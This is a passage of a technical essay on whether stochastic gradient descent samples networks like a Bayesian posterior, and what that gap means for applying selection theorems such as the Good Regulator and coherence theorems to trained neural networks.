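# Is Gradient Descent Bayesian? What the Gap Means for Selection Theorems about Neural Networks

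## What are selection theorems, gradient descent and Bayesian updating?

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about which kinds of agent, or which internal structure, an optimisation process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process may be natural selection, market competition or the training of a neural network. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its close variants, which change a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that reduce its error on the training data. In Bayesian updating, a learner gives every hypothesis a starting probability and revises all of those probabilities as evidence comes in. Arguments that apply selection theorems to neural networks often rely on the idea that SGD picks networks with roughly the probabilities that Bayesian updating would give them.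 This idea needs some defence because the two procedures are defined so differently.

### Selection theorems

John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, named these results and proposed them as a research programme for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He wanted to know the "type signature" of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature is the kinds of input and output it has. For example, "add 1" and "multiply by 2" share a type signature because each turns a number into a number. An agent's type signature, in Wentworth's sense, has three parts. Its representation is the agent's high-level components and the data structures that can stand for them, such as a utility function for its goals and a probability distribution for its beliefs. Its interfaces are the inputs and outputs that pass between those components, and between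 them and the environment. Its embedding is the relation between this abstract picture and the low-level system that implements it, such as a brain or a file of weights. A typical selection theorem assumes some of the type signature and derives some of the rest.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an explainer for newcomers, illustrates the idea with two prototype cleaning robots. One represents the world as the pixels its camera currently delivers, so if someone holds a photograph of another room up to the lens, the robot behaves as though it were in that room. The other has a model of the room that is separate from its current view, and it moves to see round the photograph. An engineer who keeps whichever prototypes clean best will end up with robots of the second design, even without selecting for a world model directly. This result depends heavily on the environment. In Pac-Man,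 the screen contains everything a player needs to know, so an array of pixels would work very well.

Wentworth adds that a selection theorem "need not directly talk about selection". It can be a statement about optima (the candidates with the best attainable score), about "broad" optima, or about "most" optima. In a neural network, a broad optimum is one where the loss stays low when the weights shift a little. The coherence theorems, his standard example, have this form. They concern betting strategies that no other strategy dominates, and they don't explain how anyone would arrive at such a strategy. To draw a conclusion about selection, the reader has to assume that some process will find the optimum. If the theorem is about "most" optima, the reader also needs a way of counting or measuring them to say that a property is common among them.

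*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves selection theorems from an agent's performance alone. The proofs treat prediction as betting. Suppose an agent must bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions, and the event has a 90% chance. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, it wins 0.9 − 0.8w of the time. Its regret, meaning the fraction of the best attainable success rate that it misses, is then 0.8w/0.9, so a regret of 5% means w is about 5.6%. Across many such tests, after many different histories, an agent with low average regret cannot too often treat two histories alike when they call for opposite and confident bets. Nayebi derives from this that the agent needs a kind of memory and a predictive model of whatever the tests cover. The proofs don't involve a learning rate, a starting point or a prior over weights, so they apply equally to agents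 produced by SGD, evolution or a programmer.

A long review posted beneath Wentworth's essay treats this omission as a principle. It compares selection theorems to the proof that no sorting method based on comparisons can beat a certain running time, which holds whatever machine does the sorting. Likewise, it counts any two optimisation processes as identical if they have the same objective, the same space of candidates and the same "optimisation power". That is safe where a theorem covers every candidate with a good enough score. But where candidates with equal scores differ internally, the choice between them depends on something other than the score, so the details of the process matter.

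### One step of gradient descent

Write θ for the full list of a network's weights and L(θ) for its loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the right answers. One step of SGD is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_B(θₜ)

where B is a small random batch of training examples, ∇L_B is the slope of the loss on that batch with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

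Suppose a network has a single weight, θ, and outputs θ times its input. θ starts at 1, and the batch holds one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to θ is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the step raises θ by 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. The next batch will hold other examples and may lower θ a little. The word "stochastic" in the method's name refers to this variation between batches.

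This process keeps only one θ at a time. A run starts from a random θ and ends at another after many steps, without recording the alternatives or estimating how plausible they were. Because the starting point and the batches are random, a second run will usually end at a different θ. So "the probability that SGD finds this network" means a frequency over many runs.

### Bayes' rule over weights

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over weight settings before any data arrive, and ends with a posterior, the distribution after conditioning on the training data S. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, give the rule in its usual form:

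p(θ | S) ∝ p(S | θ) p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior, and p(S | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the data S. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all θ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Loss and likelihood are often the same quantity in two notations. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that one can read many neural-network losses as negative log-likelihoods, which makes the posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−L(θ)). If two weight settings have equal prior probability and total losses of 1 and 3, the posterior favours the better one by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Between the two of them, the worse setting keeps about 12% of the probability. An SGD run that ends at the better setting keeps nothing of the worse one. (Some researchers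 work with a tempered posterior, in which a temperature turns the weight of the data up or down; temperature 1 gives the ordinary rule.)

To make a prediction, the Bayesian learner runs the new input through the network with every possible θ and averages the outputs, weighting each by the posterior probability of its θ. No one can compute this average exactly for all but very small networks, so researchers approximate it.

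SGD can have a prior too. Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, and minimising the sum amounts to looking for the peak of a posterior. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that this does not make the procedure Bayesian. He thinks averaging distinguishes Bayesian methods from optimisation, and a search for the single most probable θ still relies on one hypothesis. The distinction matters in high dimensions, where the peak of a posterior can sit in a region so narrow that hardly any of the total probability lies near it.

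### From weights to functions

Individual weight settings matter less than what they compute. Swap two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, and the list of weights changes while every output stays the same. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, therefore do their comparison in terms of the parameter-function map, which takes each θ to the function f that the network then computes. The map is many-to-one. Adding up the prior probability of every θ that lands on f gives

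P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

where the bracket counts 1 if θ computes f and 0 if it does not. This is the volume of f: the share of weight space, as the prior measures it, that belongs to that function. It is also the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights would compute f before any training. (A region of low loss has a volume in the same sense.) The shares are very unequal. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, review evidence that they differ by orders of magnitude from one function to another, with simple functions taking far more than complicated ones.

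Experimenters need a definition of "function" that lets them count functions. Mingard and colleagues use binary classification and define a function by the labels it gives to the training examples and to a fixed test set, typically of 100 examples. Two networks that agree on all of these labels count as the same function, even if they differ on other inputs.

Bayes' rule becomes very simple at this level if the training labels contain no noise. The likelihood of a function is 1 if it reproduces every training label and 0 if it misses any. For the functions that fit, the posterior is then

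P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the combined volume of all the functions that fit. One could sample from this posterior by drawing weights at random, throwing away every draw that gets a training label wrong, and tallying the functions that remain. Among the survivors, volume alone settles which are probable.

Mingard and colleagues define a matching quantity for SGD, P_SGD(f | S). They draw a random starting point, train until the network first classifies the whole training set correctly, record the function, and repeat this between 10,000 and a million times. The result reflects what they call the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at f. A more general term is accessibility, which means how likely training is to reach a region of weight space from its usual starting points in the time available.

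A region's volume does not determine its accessibility. Few runs will reach a large region of good solutions if it lies behind a ridge of high loss, while a large share of runs may end in a narrow gully at the foot of a long slope. Mingard and colleagues do not expect volume and accessibility to match for an arbitrary learner, but they argue that the two should correlate in neural networks because volumes there vary over so many orders of magnitude. This claim depends on the particular loss landscape, so it needs to be tested by measurement.

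Both quantities relate to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Any learner that generalises has one, because the training labels alone don't determine the labels of new inputs. In Bayesian updating with noise-free data, this bias comes entirely from the prior over functions, and therefore from the volume of parameter space that produces each function. With SGD, it can also come from the path SGD takes through parameter space.

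### A thousand weight settings

Suppose a network has only 1,000 possible weight settings, all equally likely under the prior. Sixty of them fit the training data perfectly. Of those, 54 compute function A and 6 compute function B. The two functions disagree only on some inputs outside the training data.

A has a volume of 5.4% and B a volume of 0.6%, which together make up the 6% that fits, so the Bayesian's posterior probability of A is 5.4/6, or 90%. Suppose a developer instead trains the network, starting each run from one of the same 1,000 settings, chosen at random. Following the slope of the loss leads to a setting that computes A from 600 of them, and to one that computes B from the other 400.

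| | Function A | Function B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight settings that compute it | 54 | 6 |
| Bayesian posterior | 90% | 10% |
| Starting points that lead to it | 600 | 400 |
| Share of SGD runs | 60% | 40% |

Both procedures use the same data and return only networks with zero training error, but SGD reaches some solutions from more starting points than others. On average, it reaches a setting that computes A from about 11 starting points and one that computes B from about 67. If these averages had been equal, SGD would have produced A in 90% of runs, and its output would have been indistinguishable from draws from the posterior. The SGD step doesn't guarantee equal averages, because its formula includes the local slope but not the number of settings that lie further on. Scherlis and Belrose call the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior the strong volume hypothesis.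 They think it is likely false for real networks but useful as a guide to intuition.

Suppose that every setting that computes A contains a world model and that no setting that computes B does. A theorem that most optima contain a world model would then be true, because 54 of the 60 do. Someone who used it to predict the result of training would be 90% confident that the next network would contain a world model, when the right figure is 60%. If another 150 starting points led to B, most runs would produce a network without a world model, but the theorem would still be true because the 60 optima would be the same. A theorem about every optimum would avoid this problem, provided that training reached an optimum, but no such theorem about world models holds in this example. When can a theorist use a theorem about most optima to predict what training will produce?

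## Where do arguments from selection theorems to neural networks rely on Bayes?

A theorem about most optima predicts the result of training if training finds each kind of optimum roughly in proportion to the weight the theorem gives it. If that weight is volume, SGD has to pick networks in roughly the proportions of a Bayesian posterior. Theorists who apply such a theorem to a trained network therefore make this assumption about SGD, often without stating it.

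Bayes also appears in the conclusions of several selection theorems, where a successful agent assigns probabilities to the things it can't observe and revises them by Bayes' rule, or at least acts as if it did. This describes the finished agent, however it was produced. For example, a programmer can write a Bayesian spam filter by hand. Conversely, there is no reason to expect probabilities inside networks drawn from an exact posterior for the task of multiplying two numbers.

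### The Gooder Regulator Theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that chooses an action to control an outcome, as a thermostat does. In their proof, the regulator observes the system's state, S (which no longer stands for the training data), and picks a response, R. Together, S and R determine the outcome, Z. A good regulator makes Z as predictable as possible. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof establishes much less than the title suggests. It shows that if an optimal regulator has no needless randomness, its response is a deterministic function of S. By that standard, a device that copies its input to its output is a model of the input.

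Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first lets the regulator receive an observation X that may reveal only part of S, and he asks it to maximise expected utility. After observing x, its problem is to choose the response r that maximises

Σₛ P(s | x) U(r, s)

where U(r, s) is the utility of response r in state s. The observation enters this sum only through the posterior P(s | x). Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It behaves like a machine that calculates the posterior, throws the observation away and then acts. But a table listing the right response to each observation would behave in the same way, with no posterior anywhere in it.

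To get a posterior inside the regulator, Wentworth splits the decision in two:

S → X → M → R → Z

The regulator first receives X and stores information about it in a memory, M. It later receives a second input, Y, and chooses R using only M and Y. Y and S also affect the outcome directly. In Wentworth's phrase, Y "chooses which game" the regulator will play, so the regulator has to store information about X before it knows how it will use that information.

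The theorem then needs selection for two things, high performance and a memory with as little information in it as possible. It also needs Y to be flexible enough: for any two observations with different posteriors, there must be at least one value of Y for which the best responses differ. The proof runs in both directions. If x and x′ give the same posterior, the best response is the same in every game, so a memory that distinguished them would hold surplus information. If they give different posteriors, some game calls for different responses, so a memory that merged them would lose utility. Hence

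M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

This means that the memory's states correspond one to one with the possible posteriors. (Wentworth assumes that only one optimal policy exists, to keep the proof short, and says that the result survives without this.)

Suppose an agent inspects a pump that may be faulty. A third of the time it notices a rattle, a third of the time it notices a smell of burning, and otherwise it notices nothing. The probability of a fault is 0.8 after either a rattle or a smell, and 0.2 after nothing. Later, someone offers the agent an even bet on whether the pump is faulty.

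| Memory | What it distinguishes | Bets won | Information stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state | Nothing | 60% | 0 bits |
| Two states | Rattle or smell; nothing | 80% | 0.92 bits |
| Three states | Rattle; smell; nothing | 80% | 1.58 bits |

The smallest memory that allows the best play has two states, one for a posterior of 0.8 and another for 0.2. It need not store these numbers, since it could be a switch that is on or off. If the posteriors were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the best memory would be the same switch. To learn from the agent which probabilities the switch stands for, an observer would also have to study how the agent acts on it in various games.

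Suppose there is a fourth observation, a drip, after which the probability of a fault is 0.7. With an even bet, the agent should bet on a fault at both 0.7 and 0.8, so it has no reason to distinguish them. The two-state memory is still optimal, but it no longer matches the posterior because the flexibility condition fails. The condition holds again if Y sometimes gives the agent a different choice, between paying 3 for a repair and risking a loss of 4 if the pump has a fault. The expected loss from waiting is 3.2 at a probability of 0.8, so the agent should pay, but only 2.8 at 0.7, so it should wait. An optimal agent therefore needs a third memory state.

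This third state improves the agent's performance only slightly. An agent that treats a drip like a rattle loses 0.2 when it makes a repair it should have skipped. If a quarter of inspections turn up a drip and a tenth of those end in the repair choice, the average loss is 0.005 per inspection. The theorem covers agents at the exact optimum, and a trained network could easily fall short of it by that amount.

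The demand for a small memory raises a different problem. The two-state and three-state memories win equally often, so a loss function that measures only performance can't favour the smaller one. A designer could favour it by penalising stored information or forcing that information through a narrow channel. Otherwise, the theorist has to appeal to inductive bias, and may do so by assuming that training is roughly Bayesian. For example, networks with smaller memories might occupy more of weight space. A sample from the posterior would then usually have a small memory, and so would a network trained by SGD, if SGD sampled from roughly the same posterior.

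The kind of evidence Mingard and colleagues collect would not settle this, because they identify a function only by its outputs. A network that keeps rattles and smells separate in memory can have exactly the same outputs as one that merges them. SGD and the posterior could therefore assign the same probability to every function but different probabilities to the internal structures that produce it.

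Applying the theorem to a network also requires deciding which part of the network is M. In a recurrent network, a natural candidate is the fixed-size state passed from one step to the next. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can access stored activations for all the earlier text, so it has less need to compress the past into a summary. On another reading, X is the training data, M is the finished set of weights, and Y is a new input, such as an image to classify. The theorem would then imply that ideal weights store what the training data reveal about the world and discard the rest, but it gives no reason to think that SGD produces such weights.

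Readers have sometimes overlooked these steps. One commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* welcomed it as something close to proof that networks trained on complex real-world tasks will "build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". The theorem supports this only for networks that meet its conditions, and it does not establish whether training produces such networks.

A more recent result avoids the question by proving a weaker claim. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many systems in artificial-life research perform tasks with no apparent model. It shows that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model, however the agent arose. But the model may exist only in the observer's interpretation, so an engineer can't use the result to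 work out what to look for in the weights.

### Coherence theorems

Coherence theorems also conclude that an agent is Bayesian, but the conclusion is about its behaviour. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell the agent both tickets for $1.20. Whatever the weather, the agent gets a dollar back and loses 20 cents overall. A strategy that refuses this pair of tickets and is otherwise the same does better in every case, so it dominates the agent's strategy.

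To rule out such losses, the agent's prices for the two tickets must add up to a dollar, as probabilities add up to 1. Similar arguments about other bets show that the prices must also obey the other rules of probability, including Bayes' rule for revising them after new evidence. Any undominated strategy is then equivalent to one that maximises expected utility under some probability distribution. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth describes this equivalence as behavioural, so the agent's internal machinery need not represent probabilities or utilities. An agent that looked up the right price for every ticket in a long list would be equivalent in this sense.

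The theorems also usually assume that an agent has no internal state that affects its preferences. Wentworth points out that if an agent does have such a state, an undominated strategy can pursue several utility functions together, as long as none can be increased without lowering another. Financial markets, which are hard to exploit, behave more like a committee with several utility functions than like a single Bayesian. A review beneath his essay adds that real agents' preferences change over time and may not rank every pair of options, and describes the theorems' neglect of this as a serious limitation.

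Domination by itself doesn't remove a strategy. Wentworth expects the better strategy to win "all else equal", which includes the assumptions that it is among the available candidates and that the selection process can find it. SGD finds improvements only by following the slope of a loss on particular training examples. If the training data contained many rain tickets but no dry-weather tickets, training would not directly correct the network's price for dry-weather tickets. The network might still price them sensibly because of how it generalises, or it might go on paying 60 cents, in which case a bookmaker could exploit it after deployment even though its training loss was as low as possible.

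### When selection works like Bayesian updating

Wentworth also counts as a selection theorem the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake on a bet, and in this case the mechanism of selection is explicit. Suppose two bettors start with equal wealth. Each divides all of it between rain and dry weather according to their own probabilities, and they share the pot in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. If one puts 80% on rain and the other 40%, and it rains, the first ends up with two-thirds of the money. By Bayes' rule, a learner who began with equal confidence in the two bettors' probabilities would likewise have two-thirds of it in the first bettor's after seeing rain.

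The same arithmetic governs a population of organisms that copy themselves exactly. Let p(i) be the share of the population that belongs to variant i, and f(i) its fitness, the average number of offspring. The share in the next generation is

p′(i) = p(i) f(i) / Σⱼ p(j) f(j)

This is Bayes' rule if p(i) is the prior probability of a hypothesis and f(i) is the likelihood it gives to the data. If three variants start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and have fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4, their shares are about 26%, 32% and 42% after one generation and 10%, 24% and 65% after two. The variant that was least common at the start takes over, but its early share depends on its starting share, as a posterior depends on the prior. If fitness is exp(−L), where L is a loss, then after t generations each variant's share is proportional to its starting share times exp(−tL). This is a tempered posterior, in which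 the data count t times.

In the earlier example of 1,000 weight settings, this kind of selection process would match Bayesian updating exactly. If the population starts with one copy of each setting and only those that fit the data reproduce, function A ends up with 90% of the population, which is its posterior probability. SGD, which produced A less often, carries one candidate at a time and moves it through weight space, whereas fitness reweighting shifts probability between fixed candidates. When a population has only one member, the formula gives that member probability 1, whatever its fitness. Training a thousand networks from different starting points doesn't reproduce the selection process, because no run grows at the expense of another.

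Training may well give more and more influence to subnetworks of a large network that happen to perform well at the outset, until they dominate. A defender of the Bayesian picture might treat the subnetworks as the population, but gradient descent changes a subnetwork's influence by adding to it, while Bayes' rule multiplies. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of two subnetworks' outputs, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the slope of the loss is −1 with respect to each weight. A step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weights to 0.95 and 0.15, which changes their ratio from 9:1 to about 6:1. If both subnetworks fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule would leave the ratio at 9:1. Training also changes the subnetworks themselves, whereas Bayes' rule changes only the probabilities of fixed hypotheses.

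### Is gradient descent a form of natural selection?

Another argument goes by way of biology: natural selection resembles Bayesian updating, and SGD is a form of natural selection, so SGD should resemble Bayesian updating too. For the step from SGD to natural selection, a simple model does exist. It makes six assumptions:

- The fitness function stays fixed.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length.
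- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are extremely small.
- The population consists of one parent, which splits into two offspring, of which one survives.
- Organisms do not exchange genes.

Let the parent have genome x, and let one offspring be an exact copy while the other has the genome x + δ, where δ is a random mutation. Because δ is tiny, the difference in fitness is about δ·∇f, the mutation multiplied by the slope of the fitness function. Suppose the mutant survives with probability ½ + k δ·∇f, so that fitter mutants survive a little more often. The average change in the genome is then

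E[δ(½ + k δ·∇f)] = kσ²∇f

where σ² is the variance of the mutation along each direction. The term with ½ vanishes because mutations in opposite directions cancel. What remains is a step up the slope of fitness, with a learning rate of kσ². In one dimension, with a slope of 3, mutations of 0.01 up or down, and k equal to 1, an upward mutation survives 53% of the time and a downward one 47%. The average step is 0.0003 upwards.

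The model can also apply to larger populations if we assume that each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises, or that organisms exchange genes so thoroughly that the population never splits into species.

This shows that the average step follows the gradient, which is weaker than equivalence with SGD. The randomness differs because SGD's comes from the choice of training examples, so its structure depends on the data. Suppose two weights each have an average slope of zero, but every example pushes both up or both down. SGD will move them together, whereas in the evolutionary model they drift independently because mutations have no preferred direction. Step sizes can also differ. If the fitter offspring always survives, the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one, while an SGD step grows with the slope.

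The result is also less surprising than it looks. If a search process tries tiny changes equally in all directions and tends to keep the better ones, only the gradient could give its average step a direction. The argument therefore covers a large family of methods, though they can still end up at different solutions, as SGD and its variant Adam do.

Someone who uses the analogy for a broad lesson can accept all this. For example, the lesson that selecting for success at a goal need not produce an agent that wants that goal hardly depends on the exact noise and step size. These details do matter for predicting which of many equally good networks training will produce. Where the loss is flat, the average gradient is zero, so the result depends on the noise and on the path SGD took to get there.

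More seriously, the biological argument combines two comparisons that hold under different conditions. Natural selection matches Bayes' rule when a varied population competes and the fitter variants gain at the expense of the rest. It matches gradient descent when the population has one or two members, or when its members have almost the same genome. Such a population has too little variety to reweight, so selection can't match both at once in any useful sense.

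### What each theorem needs

Three claims about Bayes and optimality are easy to confuse in these arguments. The optimality claim is that training comes close enough to the optimum for a theorem about optima to apply. How close it must come depends on the theorem and the task, as the pump example shows. The model-level claim is that a trained network, when it runs, computes or represents Bayesian posteriors about its inputs. The training-level claim is that SGD selects each network with roughly the probability that the Bayesian posterior assigns to it.

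| Theorem | Bayes in the conclusion | What an argument about trained networks must add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gooder Regulator Theorem | The memory corresponds to a posterior | The optimality claim, and a reason to expect the smallest memory |
| Coherence theorems | Behaviour matches some probability distribution | The optimality claim, across all the bets that matter |
| Nayebi's theorems on regret | None required | Low regret on the relevant tests |
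| Theorems about most optima | Varies | The optimality claim and the training-level claim |

The last column omits the model-level claim because a selection theorem might establish it. The Gooder Regulator Theorem establishes it for agents that satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the coherence theorems do not, because an agent can bet like a Bayesian without representing a posterior. Researchers can also test the claim directly by examining trained networks, and a positive result would stand whether or not any selection theorem applied.

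Nayebi's theorems require the weakest assumptions about the training process, because an engineer can measure a network's regret on the relevant tests. The Gooder Regulator Theorem would require only slightly stronger ones if the designer had built in a penalty for using memory. Without that penalty, applying the theorem to trained networks may depend on a strong form of the training-level claim, one that covers internal structure as well as outputs.

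Theorems about most optima depend directly on the training-level claim, as the example of 1,000 weight settings showed. Theorems about broad optima depend on it in a similar way, although a theorist may have other reasons to think that SGD favours broad regions. Some arguments that training produces modular networks, whose parts work largely independently, appeal to broad optima. They draw on singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its results describe which regions of weight space are probable under the posterior, so applying them to SGD requires a further argument.

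Opinions differ on whether selection theorems should cover the optimisation process. The long review leaves it out on principle, but a shorter comment beneath *Selection Theorems* praises the programme as a way of "thinking about inductive biases for agency". On that view, the theorems have to take the process into account.

The training-level claim also comes in degrees. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) call the relation between Bayesian sampling and SGD a long-standing open question. They argue that, with reasonable training settings, SGD may settle locally into a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions it can reach. A theorist could work with that posterior, provided the adjustment didn't lower the probability of networks with the property in question much more than that of networks without it.

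## Does the noise in gradient descent make it sample from a posterior?

The idea that SGD settles into a tempered posterior depends on its noise. Each batch gives a slightly wrong estimate of the slope, so at a constant learning rate the weights keep moving around regions of low loss. Under the right assumptions, the share of time they spend near each θ matches its posterior probability, so stopping a long run at an arbitrary moment amounts to drawing a sample from the posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked this out for the neighbourhood of a single minimum. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, applied a similar argument to the whole course of training.

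### From batch noise to a probability density

Let L(θ) now stand for the average loss per training example, and let b be the number of examples in a batch. If the slopes of single examples have variance σ², the slope of a batch has variance σ²/b. By the central limit theorem, the error in the batch's slope should be roughly Gaussian when b is large. Smith and Le looked at one weight in the output layer of an untrained network. The distribution of its slopes across single images had two separate peaks, but the distribution of averages over batches of 30 had one peak with a slight skew.

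With Gaussian errors, an SGD step becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + η(σ/√b) ξₜ

where ξₜ is fresh noise with variance 1 for every weight. Each step moves θ downhill and adds random variance of η²σ²/b to each weight.

Physicists have a continuous-time model of this kind of motion, Langevin dynamics, which describes a particle that slides downhill while molecules jostle it:

dθ = −∇L(θ) ds + √(2T) dW

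Here s is time, W is a random walk in continuous time and T is the temperature. Over a short time Δs, the particle moves downhill by ∇L(θ)Δs and picks up random variance of 2TΔs. If one SGD step takes up a time of η, the downhill movements match. The random movements match as well if 2Tη = η²σ²/b, so

T = ησ²/(2b)

A higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes the motion hotter.

The long-run density p(θ) is easiest to find with a single weight. The slope carries probability downhill at a rate of −L′p, while the noise spreads it from crowded places to sparse ones at a rate of −Tp′. In the long run the two flows cancel at every point. Then p′/p = −L′/T, which gives

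p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T)

The same formula holds with many weights.

The posterior has this form too. If L includes a suitable penalty to represent the prior, the posterior on N examples is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)). SGD would therefore sample from it at a temperature of 1/N. (Smith and Le use the total loss in place of the average, so in their units the posterior has a temperature of 1.)

### A temperature 25 times too high

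Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 examples with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and a noise variance of 1 per example. The temperature of SGD is then 0.1/(2 × 100) = 0.0005, which is 25 times the 1/50,000 = 0.00002 needed to sample from the posterior. Its long-run density is a tempered posterior in which each example counts for a twenty-fifth of its weight in the true posterior, as though the developer had only 2,000 examples. The higher temperature also weakens the prior by a factor of 25, so the developer would have to make the penalty 25 times as strong to keep the original prior.

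The wrong temperature is less of a problem for a theorem about exact optima than for one about nearly optimal networks. For example, if one bowl-shaped minimum, A, has a total loss 5 lower than another, B, but B has 50 times A's volume, the posterior favours A by e⁵ to 50, or about 3 to 1. At 25 times the temperature, the factor from A's lower loss shrinks from 148 to 1.2 while the volume ratio stays the same, so SGD would favour B by about 41 to 1. If the two minima had exactly equal losses, their relative probability would depend only on their volumes at either temperature.

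The developer can correct the temperature by lowering the learning rate to 0.004 or raising the batch size to about 2,500. Mandt and colleagues derive a formula for the best constant learning rate, 2b/N divided by the average noise variance, and it also gives 0.004. They also show that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes only the scale of the long-run spread near a minimum. The common momentum setting of 0.9 multiplies the temperature by 10, which would make the original run 250 times too hot.

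Mandt and colleagues propose this tuning as a way to deliberately sample from a posterior with little computation. Developers ordinarily choose learning rates and batch sizes for speed and accuracy, and neither goal moves T towards 1/N. Researchers who want posterior samples usually add Gaussian noise to each step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. As its learning rate shrinks, the added noise dominates the batch noise and the long-run density approaches the exact posterior.

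Smith and Le's experiments show that the amount of noise matters in practice. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that, at a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the number of training examples above about 20,000. Both results fit the idea that a particular value of ηN/b works best. But Smith and Le measured accuracy, not how often SGD reached different weights, so their results would fit any account in which noise drives SGD out of narrow minima.

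### Noise that differs by direction

So far σ² has been the same for every weight, but Smith and Le say that real batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the weights move.

Mandt and colleagues handle the first problem near a minimum, where the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl. They do not require equal noise in every direction, but they still assume that the noise is Gaussian and constant within the bowl, and that the steps are small enough for the continuous-time model. If a direction has curvature a and noise variance c, and the noise in different directions is independent, the long-run variance of the weights along that direction is ηc/(2ba), while the posterior's variance is 1/(Na). Each direction therefore has its own temperature, ηc/(2b).

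Noise tends to be larger in directions with higher curvature. In statistical theory, the two are equal near the optimum of a model whose probabilities fit the data well, so c = a. Suppose the developer's network has one steep direction with curvature 1 and one shallow direction with curvature 0.01.

| | Steep direction | Shallow direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature and noise variance | 1 | 0.01 |
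| Posterior variance | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| Long-run variance under SGD | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| SGD's temperature relative to the posterior's | 25 | 0.25 |

The same run has too much variance in the steep direction and too little in the shallow one, and no single learning rate can correct both. The best learning rate by Mandt and colleagues' formula is about 0.008, which still makes the variance twice the posterior's in the steep direction and one-fiftieth of the posterior's in the shallow one.

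Their remedy is to multiply each step by the inverse of the full noise covariance matrix, which under their assumptions gives samples from the exact posterior. On linear and logistic regression problems with a single optimum and few weights, they found that the tuned long-run density came close to the true posterior. For a network with a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries. If the network has more weights than training examples, the matrix has no inverse, because the examples' slopes can't produce noise in every direction.

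In the table, SGD's long-run density is round, although the bowl is ten times as long in the shallow direction as in the steep one. Langevin dynamics would produce the same density on a loss surface with equal curvature in both directions. More generally, we can write any long-run density as exp(−Φ/T) for some function Φ. The density then minimises what physicists call a free energy, which is the average of Φ minus T times the entropy (a measure of how spread out the density is).

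Variational inference approximates a posterior by optimisation, usually by minimising a free energy. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) analyses SGD in these terms, using a free energy that depends on a function Φ. When the noise is even and constant, Φ is the training loss L, and SGD approximates a tempered posterior. When the noise is uneven, SGD still minimises a free energy, but Φ is generally some other function, so posterior probabilities calculated correctly from L could still give a wrong picture of where SGD spends its time. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) uses a similar result for SGD with a very small constant learning rate, in which the long-run density concentrates around the minima of a function that need not be L. Its proof assumes a finite number of isolated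 minima, whereas networks have connected sets of minima.

Chaudhari and Soatto's title continues "converges to limit cycles for deep networks". According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), which summarises this part of their work, uneven noise and degenerate losses can produce steady circular currents, with the weights oscillating around a critical point. Suppose, for example, that batches tend to push two weights up together or down together, and the loss pulls the second weight back faster than the first. After a push in either direction, the second weight returns before the first. Plotted with the first weight on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, both round trips run clockwise, so the weights keep circulating even when the overall density has stopped changing. This circulation doesn't by itself rule out a posterior,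 since some deliberate sampling methods also circulate, but it means that the simple argument in which the two flows cancel at every point no longer applies.

### Noise that differs by place

The derivation also needs the noise to be the same everywhere. With one weight and a temperature T(θ) that varies, balancing the flows gives a density proportional to

(1/T(θ)) exp(−∫ L′(θ)/T(θ) dθ)

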